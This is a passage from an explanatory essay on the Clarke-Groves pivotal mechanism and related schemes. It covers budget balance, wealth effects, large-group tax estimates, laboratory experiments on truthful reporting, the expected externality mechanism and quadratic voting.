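The designer can add or subtract an extra amount for each neighbour, but it may depend only on what the other one reports. Across the top and bottom rows, each neighbour's extra amount appears once with the other gaining and once with the other losing. The same is true across the two middle rows, so the extra amounts add the same sum, E, to each pair of rows. Total payments to the neighbours are $20 + E in the top and bottom rows and $10 + E in the middle rows. These can't both be zero, so in at least one of the four cases money must leave the two neighbours or come in from outside.

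#### How much can the group get back?

Since some money has to leave the group, later authors looked for ways to reduce the amount. A refund doesn't distort incentives if it doesn't depend on the recipient's own report. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy bid for a turn on something they own in common, and the turn is worth $100, $80 and $50 to them. Ana wins and pays $80, but there is no seller to keep it. The group can give each of them a third of the lower of the other two bids. Ana and Ben get $16.67 each and Cy gets $26.67, which returns $60 of the $80.

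The principle behind this refund, due to Martin Bailey and Ruggiero Cavallo, is to find the smallest total tax that any report from the recipient could have produced, given the others' reports, and to give her an equal share of it. This doesn't help for public projects with equal cost shares, because the smallest possible total is always zero. For the first person in Apt's example, the other two together value the project at $25, which is more than their $20 share of the cost. If she had reported $30, the project would have been built and nobody would have been pivotal. The smallest possible total tax is therefore zero, and she gets no refund.

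*Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Apt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) proves that when people split the cost of a project equally, any Groves mechanism that never needs outside money and collects less than the pivotal mechanism for some sets of reports must collect more for others. A mechanism could still collect less on average if the designer knows roughly which reports to expect. The result also depends on the equal split. With unequal shares and at least three people, refunding some of the tax can in some cases make some participants better off and none worse off. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2012) notes that Hervé Moulin proved a similar result in 1986 for choices among options that cost nothing.

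The group can save some of the money if its members report one after another. Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2008), in *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems*, give the example of a $300 project that is worth $110, $80 and $110 to three people who would pay $100 each. If they report at the same time, the group builds, and the first and third each owe a $10 tax. If they report in turn, the third can see that the total, with her own $110, has reached $300, and she can report $300 instead. She still owes $10, but the first person is no longer pivotal and owes nothing. If everyone behaves this way, some order of reporting always brings the taxes down to zero. But voters 1 and 3 used the same exaggeration to win their vote, and a group that encourages it to spare others the tax may find it hard to stop people from using it to cheat.

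*Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (2007) argues that research that insists on truthful reporting and compromises on everything else has limited practical value. The expected externality mechanism of 1979 instead weakens the guarantee of truthful reporting to balance the budget, relying on what voters expect of one another.

### Counting in dollars

The proof also assumes that a voter's wealth doesn't affect what she would pay. A voter who would pay $32 for A over B and $22 for B over C, but only $50 rather than $54 for A over C, breaks this assumption. No single set of dollar values for A, B and C can match all three amounts.

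Suppose she reports $50 for A, $22 for B and nothing for C, which understates her preference for A over B by $4. If the others would choose B without her, and prefer it to A by $30, she would gladly pay $30 to have A, but her report leaves her with B. She could correct this by reporting $54 for A. But if the others would choose C without her, and prefer it to A by $52, she would then pay $52 for a change worth $50 to her. Tideman and Tullock think she should guess which option the others would choose and accurately report how the rest compare with it. Her best report then depends on what she expects the others to do, although the tax had seemed to make such guesses unnecessary.

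The same difficulty arises with quantities. How much street lighting the innkeeper wants depends on her income, which depends on her tax, which depends on what the others report. In principle, everybody could refuse to report until everybody else had reported. Tideman and Tullock reply that the taxes are so small that people can report based on their best guess about their incomes. That seems right for street lighting, but less convincing when a decision could cost someone a large part of what they own.

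Sinn (1986), in *Sufficient Conditions for a Vanishing Clarke Tax*, adds that the tax doesn't depend on what a person can afford, so it could bankrupt someone. A single vote between two options can't bankrupt a voter who never reports more than she has, because her tax never exceeds her report. But a voter with $1,000 could honestly report $800 on each of two proposals and owe as much as $1,600 if both reports were pivotal.

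Even when wealth effects are too small to change anyone's report, a rich person's wishes count for more. The resident who would pay $500 to be rid of a bus stop still outweighs the ten poorer ones who would pay $40 each to keep it. His $400 tax makes him answer for their loss in a sense, but he still comes out ahead and they receive none of the money. Under majority rule they would have won ten votes to one. Quadratic voting, a later scheme in which people also pay for influence, faces the same objection.

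Tideman and Tullock take the distribution of wealth as given. They say the process could also redistribute income, but leave the explanation for later papers. The obstacle is that a proposal to move $100 from a rich resident to a poor one is worth $100 to one and minus $100 to the other, so their reports cancel out and any administrative cost would defeat it. The proposal can pass only if other residents are willing to pay for it to happen.

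### People who would rather not take part

In the case of the house and the park, the occupant can keep his house and still owe most of what it is worth to him. Suppose that fifty neighbours each report that a park would be worth $3,000 to them, or $150,000 in total, and that the house is worth $200,000 to its occupant. He keeps it, but he owes a pivotal tax of $150,000, because without his report the others would have chosen the park. The neighbours could propose the park again next year.

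The constitutional limits that Tideman and Tullock had in mind would protect the owner, but that protection would come entirely from the constitution. The group couldn't use the pivotal mechanism to adopt such limits without exposing the owner to the same danger, since the neighbours could report that they preferred to have no limits.

A truthful voter never does worse under the mechanism than if she had stayed at home. In *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem*, Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976) point out that preserving this guarantee limits how much the group can collect. If it charged more, some people might refuse to take part, and the remaining reports would give a biased picture of the whole group.

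But people can gain by staying out of the project itself, as opposed to the vote. In Apt's first example, three people value a $30 project at $6, $7 and $25 and build it at $10 each. The first two would leave the group if that freed them from paying. The third would then have to pay $30 for something worth $25 to her, so the project would fail even though it is worth $38 to the three of them. Cost shares of $6, $7 and $17 would satisfy everybody, but the group would have to know the values to set them. So the mechanism needs someone with the power to make people pay their shares, and it fits a town council better than a club that people can leave.

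### Large groups

Several of these objections weaken as the group grows, because the taxes shrink. Tideman and Tullock estimated the taxes for a country choosing how much to spend on a public good. With N voters, each pays about 1/N of every dollar spent. They thought it implausible that the average gap between this share and what another dollar of spending is worth to a voter would exceed about 1/N. They also assumed that the other voters would want about 2 percent less if the price rose by 1 percent. With a gap of 1/N, the triangle that makes up a voter's tax is then about 1/N of her ordinary share of the cost.

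In a town of 1,000 people that spends $1 million, each person's share is $1,000. The pivotal tax adds about $1 per person, or about $1,000 in total. For the annual US federal budget, Tideman and Tullock estimated the total at around $2,000, or a thousandth of a cent per person. Administering the vote would cost more than that, so they thought the waste could be ignored.

They reached this figure by rough argument, and Sinn later supplied a proof under weaker conditions. He showed that the taxes become a negligible share of spending as the population grows, even if the government assigns the cost shares badly. This holds as long as the spread of the shares and the spread of people's valuations, each relative to its average, grow more slowly than the square root of the population.

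For yes-or-no decisions, Green and colleagues found that the total tax grows with the size of the group, N, but only as its square root. Suppose people's values for a project follow a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation s. For large N, the expected total is then about 0.2 × s × √N. If s is $50, a town of 10,000 people would pay about $1,000 in all, or 10 cents each, and a city of a million would pay about $10,000, or one cent each.

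Taxes are highest in this case. If the average value is clearly above or below zero, the vote is so lopsided that hardly anyone can change it, and the total tax falls towards zero very quickly. Green and colleagues also proved that a large group can share out the tax revenue equally without doing much damage, which Tideman and Tullock had only supposed. If a voter expects the others' values to follow the same bell curve, her best report gets closer to her true value as the group grows.

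In a large group, the waste therefore becomes negligible, but so does the amount voters pay for the harm they cause. In the town of 10,000, the losing side would lose about $200,000 in total and the winning side would pay about $1,000, because almost no one on the winning side changed the result alone.

#### Why bother to find out?

A resident who would gain $50 from the town's project has about one chance in 250 of being pivotal. If she is, she gains $25 on average after tax, so reporting her value instead of staying at home is worth about 10 cents to her. In the city of a million it is worth one cent. Her expected tax equals these amounts. As Tideman and Tullock say, when the triangles go to zero, so does the motive to bother reporting.

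She has even less reason to find out what the project would do for her. Tideman and Tullock thought that voters would have somewhat stronger motives to decide sensibly than under majority rule, but voters also have to do more, since they must state an amount of money instead of a yes or no. The economist Anthony Downs had made the general point about elections in 1957. If studying an issue takes an evening and the chance of affecting the result is tiny, most people won't study it.

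Green and Laffont model this in *Imperfect Personal Information and the Demand Revealing Process*. Each voter starts with only a vague estimate of what a project is worth to her, centred on zero, and can learn the exact amount at a cost that varies from voter to voter. Voters who learn the amount report it truthfully, while the rest do best to report zero, their average estimate. Green and Laffont showed that there is a cut-off cost above which it isn't worth finding out, and that this cut-off falls towards zero as the group grows. The number of informed voters still rises, but their share of the group shrinks.

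Their remedy is to ask only a random sample. If the town polled 100 residents instead of 10,000, the one who would gain $50 would have about one chance in 25 of being pivotal, and a truthful report would be worth about $1 to her. A smaller sample gives its members a stronger reason to think but is more likely to misrepresent the town, so the best size balances the two. Under the model's assumptions, a well-chosen sample can give a better result than asking everybody, though not as good as if people knew their own values without effort.

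Green and Laffont saw that this could introduce a bias. If the people who find it easy to study a project also tend to like it, the informed reports will overstate its value to the town. The town could pay everyone in the sample to study the project, but it could not check that they had done so.

The tax does not correct uninformed reports. A resident who wrongly believes that a bypass will make her street quieter reports too high a value for it. If she is pivotal, she pays the loss the others report, the same amount as someone who gave the same report after a month's study. The others' reports may be just as careless, in which case the tax is based on losses that nobody has checked.

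### The exchange of 1977

Groves became one of the critics of using his own principle to make public decisions. In 1977 he and the economist John Ledyard listed five objections in *Some Limitations of Demand Revealing Processes*, published in the journal *Public Choice*. The process usually wastes money, and it can bankrupt people. It may be unstable, so that a group that keeps adjusting its reports and taxes never settles. Some individuals can manipulate it, and groups can manipulate it even when wealth has no effect on what people would pay.

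In their published comment, Tideman and Tullock accepted that these limitations were real but denied that they were serious enough to rule out the process. They added a sixth, that people have too little motive to report their preferences accurately, and considered it more serious than the other five. They also pointed out that every method of collective choice has this problem. The two sides therefore agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether any other method would do better.

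Groves and Ledyard had designed an alternative, a tax rule that always balances the budget, leads to an efficient result, and doesn't assume that wealth leaves people's preferences unchanged. Among efficient mechanisms, truth is always the best report only in Groves mechanisms, so they gave up that property. Under their rule, people reveal what a little more of the public good is worth to them only at a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of reports in which each person's report is the best reply to the others' actual reports. The innkeeper can fill in her report for Clarke's tax without thinking about anyone else, but under this rule she has to know what the others will report.

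Green and colleagues called this alternative "a crucial breakthrough" because it dealt with the whole economy instead of one project at a time. But they noted that people might manipulate the rounds of announcements and revisions the group would need to reach the equilibrium. For example, a resident might understate how much she wants lighting in the early rounds to draw larger offers from the others.

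Greenberg, Mackay and Tideman (1977) made the same point. They granted that the tax rule was ingenious, but doubted that a Nash equilibrium was relevant to free-riding unless someone could explain how people would reach one. When they treated the rule as a process over time, they found weaknesses that Clarke's tax doesn't always share. Because Clarke's tax doesn't balance the budget, they concluded that neither mechanism is better in every respect, but they expected the practical losses to be larger under the new rule.

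Groves and Ledyard replied that nobody had conclusively shown the demand-revealing process to be superior to the alternatives, and that finding out which was best would take more theory and more evidence from real behaviour.

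## 1983 to 2022: do people report truthfully in practice?

Even if reporting truthfully is always best for a voter, voters may not realize it. Tideman (1983), in *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, tried the tax with groups of 10 to 60 people and found it somewhat time-consuming but not otherwise difficult to use. Many members liked that it took account of how strongly they felt. Others strongly resisted the departure from one person, one vote.

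About one decision in ten differed from the result under majority rule. These reversals were worth 2.25 percent of the net benefit of making every decision efficiently, while the taxes came to 3.04 percent. A group that discarded the revenue would therefore have done slightly better with majority rule, though Tideman expected the taxes to shrink as a percentage in larger groups.

A study like this can't check whether people's reports are true, because only the members of a real group know what its options are worth to them. Later experimenters avoided this problem by assigning the values. They told a participant that a project was worth, say, $9 to her and paid her accordingly, so any report other than $9 was false.

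Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, tested the pivotal mechanism with groups of five and ten people. They explained the rule to participants, who each knew only their own value. Fewer than one report in ten was truthful. The losses were much larger than the experimenters had expected, and they left the cause open. They wrote that they did not believe the mechanism "warrants further practical consideration" (quoted in Saijo and Yamato 2007, a Japanese article on *Secure Implementation*).

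Kawagoe and Mori (2001), in *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, got a similar result when they gave participants only the rule: 16 percent of reports were truthful. When they also gave each participant a table of her earnings for every combination of reports, 47 percent were truthful. Participants who had no table but experienced several different values for the project also reported closer to the truth than those given only the rule.

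People might misreport because they don't understand the rule, because a false report costs them too little, or because they care about something besides their own earnings. Later experiments found some evidence for each.

### Lies that cost nothing

Suppose two people are considering a project that costs 122 points, which they would split equally. It is worth 70 to one of them, and each can report 50, 70 or 90. Noriko Soyama's and Toru Mori's experiments used these figures. The table shows what the first person ends up with, after her share of the cost and any tax:

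| Her report | Other reports 50 | Other reports 70 | Other reports 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | −9 | 9 |
| 70 (true) | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 90 | −2 | 9 | 9 |

No report beats the truth in any column, but in every column at least one false report does equally well, so economists call the truth only *weakly* best. A participant who reports 90 and earns 9 has no sign that she did anything wrong. Kawagoe and Mori argued that people can't easily see that telling the truth is best unless they understand the whole table.

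The incentive is different when a group chooses how much of something to buy. Almost any false report then changes the quantity, so telling the truth is *strictly* best. The innkeeper who wanted more street lighting, for example, lost money whether she exaggerated or understated its value to her.

Soyama and Mori (2009) compared the two cases in a Japanese paper on how people learn to report truthfully under the pivotal mechanism. Twenty students played the yes-or-no version twice, with different costs, and 33 students played a version with a quantity to choose. Each student played 18 rounds against a computer program that picked its reports at random, and the true figure was always 70.

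| | Yes or no | How much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful reports, rounds 1 to 9 | 49.2% | 45.5% |
| Truthful reports, rounds 10 to 18 | 57.8% | 85.9% |
| Participants who were truthful in each of the last three rounds | 25.0% | 81.8% |

Random guessing would give 33 percent, so the yes-or-no players did only moderately better than chance even after nine rounds of practice. The two versions started out about equal, and Soyama and Mori infer that the students who learned to tell the truth learned it from their earnings rather than from the instructions. In their simulations, players who followed simple learning rules, such as changing a report after earnings fell, also learned faster in the version with a quantity.

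The yes-or-no players' penalties were no smaller overall than the other players', so they probably lacked a regular penalty rather than a large one. With the payoffs in the table and a random opponent, reporting 50 cost a yes-or-no player about 480 yen a round on average, and reporting 90 cost about 53 yen. In most sessions of the other version, either false report cost 160 yen every time, while the yes-or-no players paid nothing for a false report in most rounds.

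A regular penalty isn't always enough, though. In an earlier experiment by Kawagoe and Mori, groups of five chose a quantity, and each person had ten possible reports. Only 20 percent of the reports were truthful. Soyama and Mori attribute this to the payoff table, which was too large to explore in ten rounds.

The best result for the Groves family also comes from an experiment in which people chose a quantity. Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, describe the experiment, which Healy published in 2006. Groups of five, whose members didn't know each other's preferences, chose a level of a public good under five different rules. The VCG mechanism was the most efficient of the five, which also included Groves and Ledyard's tax rule. Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, reports that other experimenters had found that people do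 reach the equilibrium under Groves and Ledyard's rule, but only after several hundred rounds with the same participants.

### Forgetting the tax

Some people understand the vote but overlook the tax, as Soyama and Mori (2007) had found in an earlier Japanese paper on how changes in the setting affect people's choices under the mechanism. Their participants could report 3, 9 or 15. Suppose two people would each pay 11 for a project that costs 22, and it is worth 9 to one of them. She would lose 2 if it went ahead, so if she forgets about the tax, she reports 3 to stop it. If the other person reports 15, the project fails, but she owes a tax of 4, because the other person would have gained 4. If she had reported 9, the project would have gone ahead and she would have lost only 2.

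Four of the ten students in this experiment made this mistake most of the time. When Soyama and Mori lowered the cost to 20, students could lose up to 4 points by making the mistake instead of 2, and only one of the ten still made it. The share of truthful reports rose from 65.8 to 81.7 percent. The students always faced the higher cost first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

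Soyama and Mori then tried two ways of helping a new group of 11 students. First, they had the students work out the payoffs in four sample cases and then announced the answers. This didn't help. The students reported truthfully 59.1 percent of the time when the project cost 22 and 52.3 percent when it cost 14, compared with 65.8 and 74.2 percent for the first ten students, who had done no exercises. Next, they handed out complete payoff tables, and truthful reports rose to 90.9 percent at both costs. The paper prints identical choices for each student at the two costs, so one set may be a copying error, but the rise is large either way.

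A tax can't induce a voter to report truthfully if she ignores it when working out her payoff. Experimenters could fill in a payoff table for each student because they had assigned her value. A town council couldn't solve the problem by printing such tables on the ballot, because it would need to know each voter's value, which is what it is trying to find out.

### Two people who are both wrong

Saijo and Yamato accept that confusion may explain some false reports, but they think the deeper problem is that the mechanism has Nash equilibria in which people report falsely and the group makes the wrong decision. Suppose a project costs nothing to carry out and is worth −$6 to one person and $8 to another, so it should go ahead. The first reports −$20 and the second reports $1. The project fails, and the first person pays a tax of $1. Neither can gain by changing only their own report. The first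 would have to accept a project that harms him by $6 to save $1, and the second would have to report more than $20 and then pay $20 for something worth $8 to him. These reports are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

The pair may even prefer the wrong decision. If both tell the truth, the project goes ahead, the first person loses $6, and the second gains $8 but pays a $6 tax. The project is worth $2 to them together, but they lose $6 to the tax, so they end up $4 worse off than if both had reported zero or less. In that case the project would have failed and nobody would have paid anything.

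Saijo, Yamato and Tomas Sjöström call a mechanism *secure* if a truthful report is always a best report and every Nash equilibrium leads to the same result as truthful reports. With Timothy Cason, they compared the pivotal mechanism with a secure one in an experiment published in 2006. For the pivotal mechanism, they used the values −6 and 8 and let each person choose among 25 numbers. Of the 625 possible pairs of reports, 327 are Nash equilibria, and in 165 of these the project fails.

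The secure mechanism is a Groves mechanism in which two people each report their preferred level of a public good, and the group adopts the average. Each person's loss is the squared distance between that average and the level she really prefers. She also pays a charge equal to the other person's loss, calculated from the other person's report. Misreporting by e adds e²/2 to her total loss, whatever the other person reports. For example, someone who prefers a level of 12 and reports 16 always loses 8 more than if she had reported 12.

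Cason and colleagues ran two sessions of 20 people for each mechanism, one at Tokyo Metropolitan University and one at Purdue University. To give the pivotal mechanism its best chance, they showed participants payoff tables without explaining the rules. Participants played eight or ten rounds, each with a new partner. Both partners chose their best report in 81 percent of the 180 pairings under the secure mechanism, compared with 50 percent of pairings under the pivotal mechanism.

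The results don't quite fit the explanation. Under the pivotal mechanism, the project wrongly failed in 30 of the 180 pairings, but the two partners were in a bad equilibrium in only one of these. In the other 29, at least one partner could have done better by changing her own report. Bad equilibria are numerous in theory, but these participants almost never reached one. The secure mechanism may have done better because nearly every false report under it lowers the payoff of the person making it. Soyama and Mori explain their results the same way.

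The pivotal sessions also show that people can misreport and still make the right decision. In half of the pairings, at least one partner did not give her best report, but five out of six reached the right decision.

Secure mechanisms can't replace the pivotal mechanism for ordinary votes. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato proved that if a group chooses from a finite list of options and its members may have any preferences, no mechanism that always makes the efficient decision is secure. The secure mechanism works because the level can vary continuously and each person has a single favourite level. Saijo doubts that even secure mechanisms would be useful in practice, because they still ask people to state their preferences. He cites the recount in Florida after the 2000 US presidential election as a sign of how hard it is for people to convey even part of what they want.

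### A simpler rival

Instead of taxing anyone, a group could ask each member to offer a contribution. If the offers cover the cost, the group goes ahead and everyone pays what they offered. Otherwise, everyone keeps their money. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use this rule. As with the footbridge, people have a reason to understate how much they value the project, so in theory this rule is much easier to manipulate than the pivotal mechanism.

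*The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* (Homma, Iba and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rules on a project that costs 20 and is worth 9 to one person and 13 to another. Each person started with 20 units of money, and both knew each other's values. If they report truthfully under the pivotal mechanism, the project goes ahead and each pays 10. The first person ends up with 19, one less than she started with, so the second owes a tax of 1 and ends up with 22. Under voluntary contributions, they would naturally offer 8 and 12, which leaves each with 21.

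Under voluntary contributions, 35 of the 40 participants settled on those offers or chose them at least 80 percent of the time. Under the pivotal mechanism, 27 of the 40 did the same with one of their best reports. Voluntary contributions left the pairs with more money than the pivotal mechanism did, and were less likely to leave anyone worse off than they would have been without the project.

The 2018 working paper found that the pivotal mechanism led to the right decision more often than voluntary contributions did, but the 2022 article found no significant difference. The results probably differ because participants in the working paper saw only payoff tables, while those in the article's main experiment had the rules explained to them. The article's appendix also gives results for payoff tables, where pairs built the project in at least 93 percent of rounds under the pivotal mechanism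 and 79 percent under voluntary contributions. The article's main result is the better guide, since real voters would have only the rules.

The experiment also favours voluntary contributions, because people can only split the cost so neatly if they know each other's values, which the pivotal mechanism doesn't require. In a 1999 experiment that Homma and colleagues cite, groups relying on voluntary contributions made the right decision only about half the time, whether or not they knew each other's values.

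Some of the false reports under the pivotal mechanism were probably deliberate. If the first person reports 10 or more instead of 9, she still ends up with 19, but her partner no longer owes any tax. Three of the 20 participants in her position regularly reported more than their best report, and six did so with payoff tables, which made the effect on their partner easy to see. In the second position, three of 20 people often reported so little that the project failed, giving up a unit or two so that both partners ended up with 20. Homma and colleagues suggest that a dislike of unequal earnings could explain such choices, though they did not design the experiment to test this.

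People who understood the numbers may have misreported because they cared about other people's payoffs, which the theory assumes they don't. Better instructions can't correct misreporting of that kind.

It also weakens the tax as a way of holding voters to account. The second person makes the project happen, which lowers the first person's earnings by 1 whether she reports 8, 9 or 10. But the second person owes 2 if the first reports 8, 1 if she reports 9, and nothing if she reports 10. The mechanism therefore gives the first person no reason to get her partner's tax right.

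### Telling people the answer

The simplest remedy is to tell people that reporting truthfully is best for them. Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2022), in *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*, tried this at Osaka University with a version of Vickrey's auction. Three bidders competed for two identical objects over 25 rounds. Beforehand, some bidders received a sheet saying that they could maximise their earnings by bidding their true values, whatever the others bid. The sheet also asked them to consider whether this was true and said they could ignore the advice.

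Without the advice, 20.6 percent of bids were truthful, compared with 46.9 percent with it. To check whether bidders were just trying to please the experimenters, Masuda and colleagues gave the same advice in an auction where winners pay their own bids, which makes the advice false. *A strategy-proof mechanism should be announced to be strategy-proof* (Masuda, Sakai and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports that truthful bids there rose by only about 3 percentage points. Most of the effect in Vickrey's auction therefore seems to come from people recognising good advice.

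Before bidding, everyone took a 17-question quiz on the rules, and more than 60 percent of those in Vickrey's auction got every question right. Many of them still overbid. Without the advice, 63 percent of all bids were above the bidder's value. Understanding the rules was evidently not enough to show people that they should bid truthfully, just as practising the calculations didn't help Soyama and Mori's students. Masuda and colleagues found that the advice had a stronger effect on people with perfect scores. They also cite an experiment by Guillen and Hakimov on rules for matching people to places, such as pupils to schools. Telling people that truth was their best policy made them more truthful, but explaining the procedure in detail made them less so.

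Changing the auction format can also help. In an auction where the price rises until only one bidder is left, a bidder only has to drop out when the price passes what the object is worth to her. Li (2017) found that people chose their best strategy more often in this kind of auction than in Vickrey's, although a bidder in either does best by sticking to her true value. Li calls the rules of the rising-price auction "obviously" strategy-proof. But Masuda and colleagues point out that few mechanisms are strategy-proof and even fewer meet this stricter condition, whereas advice works with any strategy-proof mechanism.

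None of these advice experiments involved a vote. A town could put the same sentence on its ballot papers, but it would be true for a resident who votes alone and false for one who has agreed with a neighbour that both will exaggerate. Even in Osaka, more than half of the bids were still false after the experimenters had told people the answer.

### Outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments made such agreements impossible. Soyama and Mori's students played against a computer, Cason and colleagues changed the partners after every round, and Homma and colleagues forbade participants to talk. The false reports in these experiments therefore came from people acting alone, and we can't tell from them how often real voters would collude. Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2013) studied manipulation by groups experimentally in *The Pivotal Mechanism Revisited*. Voters may find it easier to agree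 to exaggerate than to work out why the truth is best for someone acting alone, because to collude they only need to understand that each should report a large number.

Real voters would also get much less practice. The students who learned to tell the truth did so by seeing their earnings after each of 18 rounds, and the value they were assigned never changed. Even if her town voted on a project every month, the resident with one chance in 250 of being pivotal would wait about 20 years, on average, before first paying the tax. Until then, exaggerating would seem to her to work as well as telling the truth.

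## 1979 to 2018: other ways to charge for influence

A voter who pays the pivotal tax once in 20 years learns little from it. The group could instead charge each voter, at every vote, the average pivotal tax for a report like theirs. In the town of 10,000, the resident who would gain $50 from the project would pay 10 cents each time.

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the *expected externality mechanism* in 1979, and so did d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*. Each person pays the average loss, or receives the average gain, that their report brings to the others, given what the others are likely to report.

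Arrow wanted to avoid wasting the money. Unlike the pivotal tax, an expected charge depends only on the payer's report, so the group can distribute the money among the other members without giving anyone a reason to misreport.

### Paying for the average loss

Consider again the two neighbours and the free footpath, from which each would either gain $10 or lose $5. Suppose the two cases are equally likely for each neighbour and independent between them. If the first neighbour reports a gain, the path opens whatever the second reports, and it is worth $2.50 to him on average. If she reports a loss, the path opens only when he reports a gain, so it is worth $5 to him on average. Under the mechanism, he pays her the average amount that corresponds to her report, and she pays him an amount calculated the same way from his.

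When both report the same thing, the credits cancel. When one reports a gain and the other a loss, the path opens and the gainer pays the loser $2.50. The budget balances in every case. Under the pivotal mechanism, the gainer would pay $5 when the reports differ, and none of it would go to the loser.

A neighbour who would gain $10 from the path expects $12.50 if she reports truthfully, because the path is certain to open and she receives a credit of $2.50. If she reports a loss instead, her credit rises to $5 but the path opens only half the time, so she expects $10. These figures leave out what she pays for her neighbour's credit, which her report doesn't affect. A neighbour who would lose $5 from the path expects to gain $2.50 by telling the truth and to lose $2.50 by lying.

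The guarantee is weaker than the pivotal mechanism's, because it holds only on average. Suppose the first neighbour would gain from the path and has heard that the second one would too. The path will open whatever she reports, so she can report a loss and collect an extra $2.50. She expects to gain by lying whenever she thinks there is more than a three in four chance that he wants the path. Reporting truthfully is best for her only if she expects him to be truthful and her beliefs are close enough to those the designer used to calculate the credits.

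D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's main result assumes that a person's own value tells them nothing about the others' values. They call this condition "very restrictive" because it implies that everyone knows what everyone else believes. They prove that a looser condition is enough when there are finitely many possible values. They also suggest that a group could use preliminary evidence to agree on a range of plausible beliefs.

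When Zeckhauser presented an early version of *Incentive-based Decentralization* at Stanford, he offered to sell Arrow a necktie on these terms. The audience helped estimate how likely Arrow was to value the tie at various amounts. Based on those estimates, Arrow would make a side payment to Zeckhauser equal to Arrow's expected gain at Zeckhauser's asking price. A lower price would increase the side payment, and Zeckhauser would do best to ask for the least he would accept. But if he had known Arrow's taste in ties better than the audience did, he could have done better with another price.

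Under this mechanism, a voter pays for her expected influence, so the charge for her report is the same whether it changed the result or the vote was a landslide. The charge is only as accurate as the designer's pre-vote forecast of everyone else's values.

### A price that rises with the square

In a large group, a voter's expected tax rises with the square of the value she reports. If the resident who would gain $50 reported $100 instead, she would be twice as likely to be pivotal and her tax when pivotal would be twice as large on average, so her expected tax would be 40 cents instead of 10. Tideman and Plassmann describe a 2013 proposal by Goeree and Zhang to charge voters this expected tax, but the government would need to know how many voters there are and how widely their values vary.

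The economist Glen Weyl and the statistician Steven Lalley removed the need for this information. Under their scheme, *quadratic voting*, people buy votes for the option they prefer and pay the square of the number they buy. In cents, one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so each extra vote costs 2 cents more than the previous one.

Suppose that 2,000 residents would each gain $10 from option A, that 1,000 would each gain $50 from option B, and that all of them think an extra vote has a 1 in 500 chance of changing the result. A vote is then worth 2 cents to each of A's supporters, who buy one, and 10 cents to each of B's supporters, who buy five. B wins by 5,000 votes to 2,000, the same ratio as the total gains of $50,000 and $20,000. Under majority rule, A would win by two to one.

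Let u be what the result is worth to a voter and p the chance that one more vote changes it, so another vote is worth pu to her. She pays v² for v votes, a cost that rises at a rate of 2v, so she stops buying when 2v = pu, or v = pu/2. If p is the same for everyone, all voters buy votes in the same proportion to their value. The side with the higher total value then gets more votes, and nobody needs to know what p is.

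Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, prove that only a squared price always has this effect. If v votes cost v to the power a, a voter buys votes in proportion to u to the power 1/(a − 1). Compare two voters, one of whom cares five times as much as the other:

| Cost of v votes | Votes the keener voter buys for each vote the other buys |
| --- | --- |
| v to the power 1.5 | 25 |
| v squared | 5 |
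| v cubed | 2.2 |
| v to a very high power | close to 1 |

As the price approaches a flat amount per vote, the voter who cares most comes to decide everything, while a price that rises more steeply with each extra vote moves the scheme towards one person, one vote.

Quadratic voting charges the same amount as the expected externality mechanism if the voters' beliefs are right. In the example, the five votes of one of B's supporters have one chance in 100 of changing the result. If they do, the others lose between nothing and $50, or $25 on average. Her expected cost to them is therefore 25 cents, which is what she paid. The group can also return the money by giving each person the average of what the others paid. The residents pay $270 in all, and each gets back about 9 cents. The supporters of A, who lost the vote, each come out 8 cents ahead, and those of B each pay 16 cents on net.

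### When the chances aren't equal

The derivation fails if people disagree about p. Suppose A's supporters think the vote is closer than B's supporters do, and put the chance that a vote matters at one in 100. Each of A's supporters would then buy five votes, and A would win by 10,000 to 5,000, although A is worth less than half as much as B.

Even voters who agree about how others will vote can have different chances of changing the result. Suppose everyone expects A to win by 60 votes. One or two extra votes for B will almost certainly change nothing, but 61 would reverse the result and cost $37.21. Anyone who would gain $50 from B should buy 61 votes, not the handful given by the formula. A lead this small can't last if many people are in that position. If no one would gain more than $50 from B, buying a reversal stops being worthwhile once the lead reaches about 70, because it would then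 cost $50.41.

In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), Lalley and Weyl had worked out what happens in equilibrium. They assume that each person's value is an independent draw from a distribution that everyone knows, and that the outcome shifts smoothly across a narrow range of near-ties. If the average value is zero, people buy votes almost in proportion to their values. If it isn't, most people still do, but anyone on the losing side with an extreme enough value, whom Lalley and Weyl call an "extremist", buys enough votes to overturn the result alone. The chance that a group contains an extremist is inversely proportional to the group's size. In both cases, the expected loss from wrong decisions shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

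The evidence on quadratic voting in smaller groups is encouraging but limited. Lalley and Weyl cite simulations in which it rarely lost more than a few percent of the possible benefit, while majority rule could lose nearly all of it. In laboratory experiments, participants bought votes roughly in proportion to how much they valued the outcome, though not in the exact numbers that theory predicts. Lalley and Weyl advise against using the scheme in politics or corporate governance without more small-scale trials.

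Collusion is again a weakness, because votes are cheaper when more people share the buying. Five votes cost one person 25 cents, but they cost five people 1 cent each. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) treats collusion as the scheme's most worrying disadvantage, but the gain for a small group is modest. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers two voters with fixed budgets and different favourite projects. If each has 100 tokens, each can cast 10 votes for their own favourite. If both instead put 50 tokens on each project, each project gets about 14 votes, or √2 times as many. Under the pivotal mechanism, by contrast, two voters who exaggerate together can win any decision and pay nothing.

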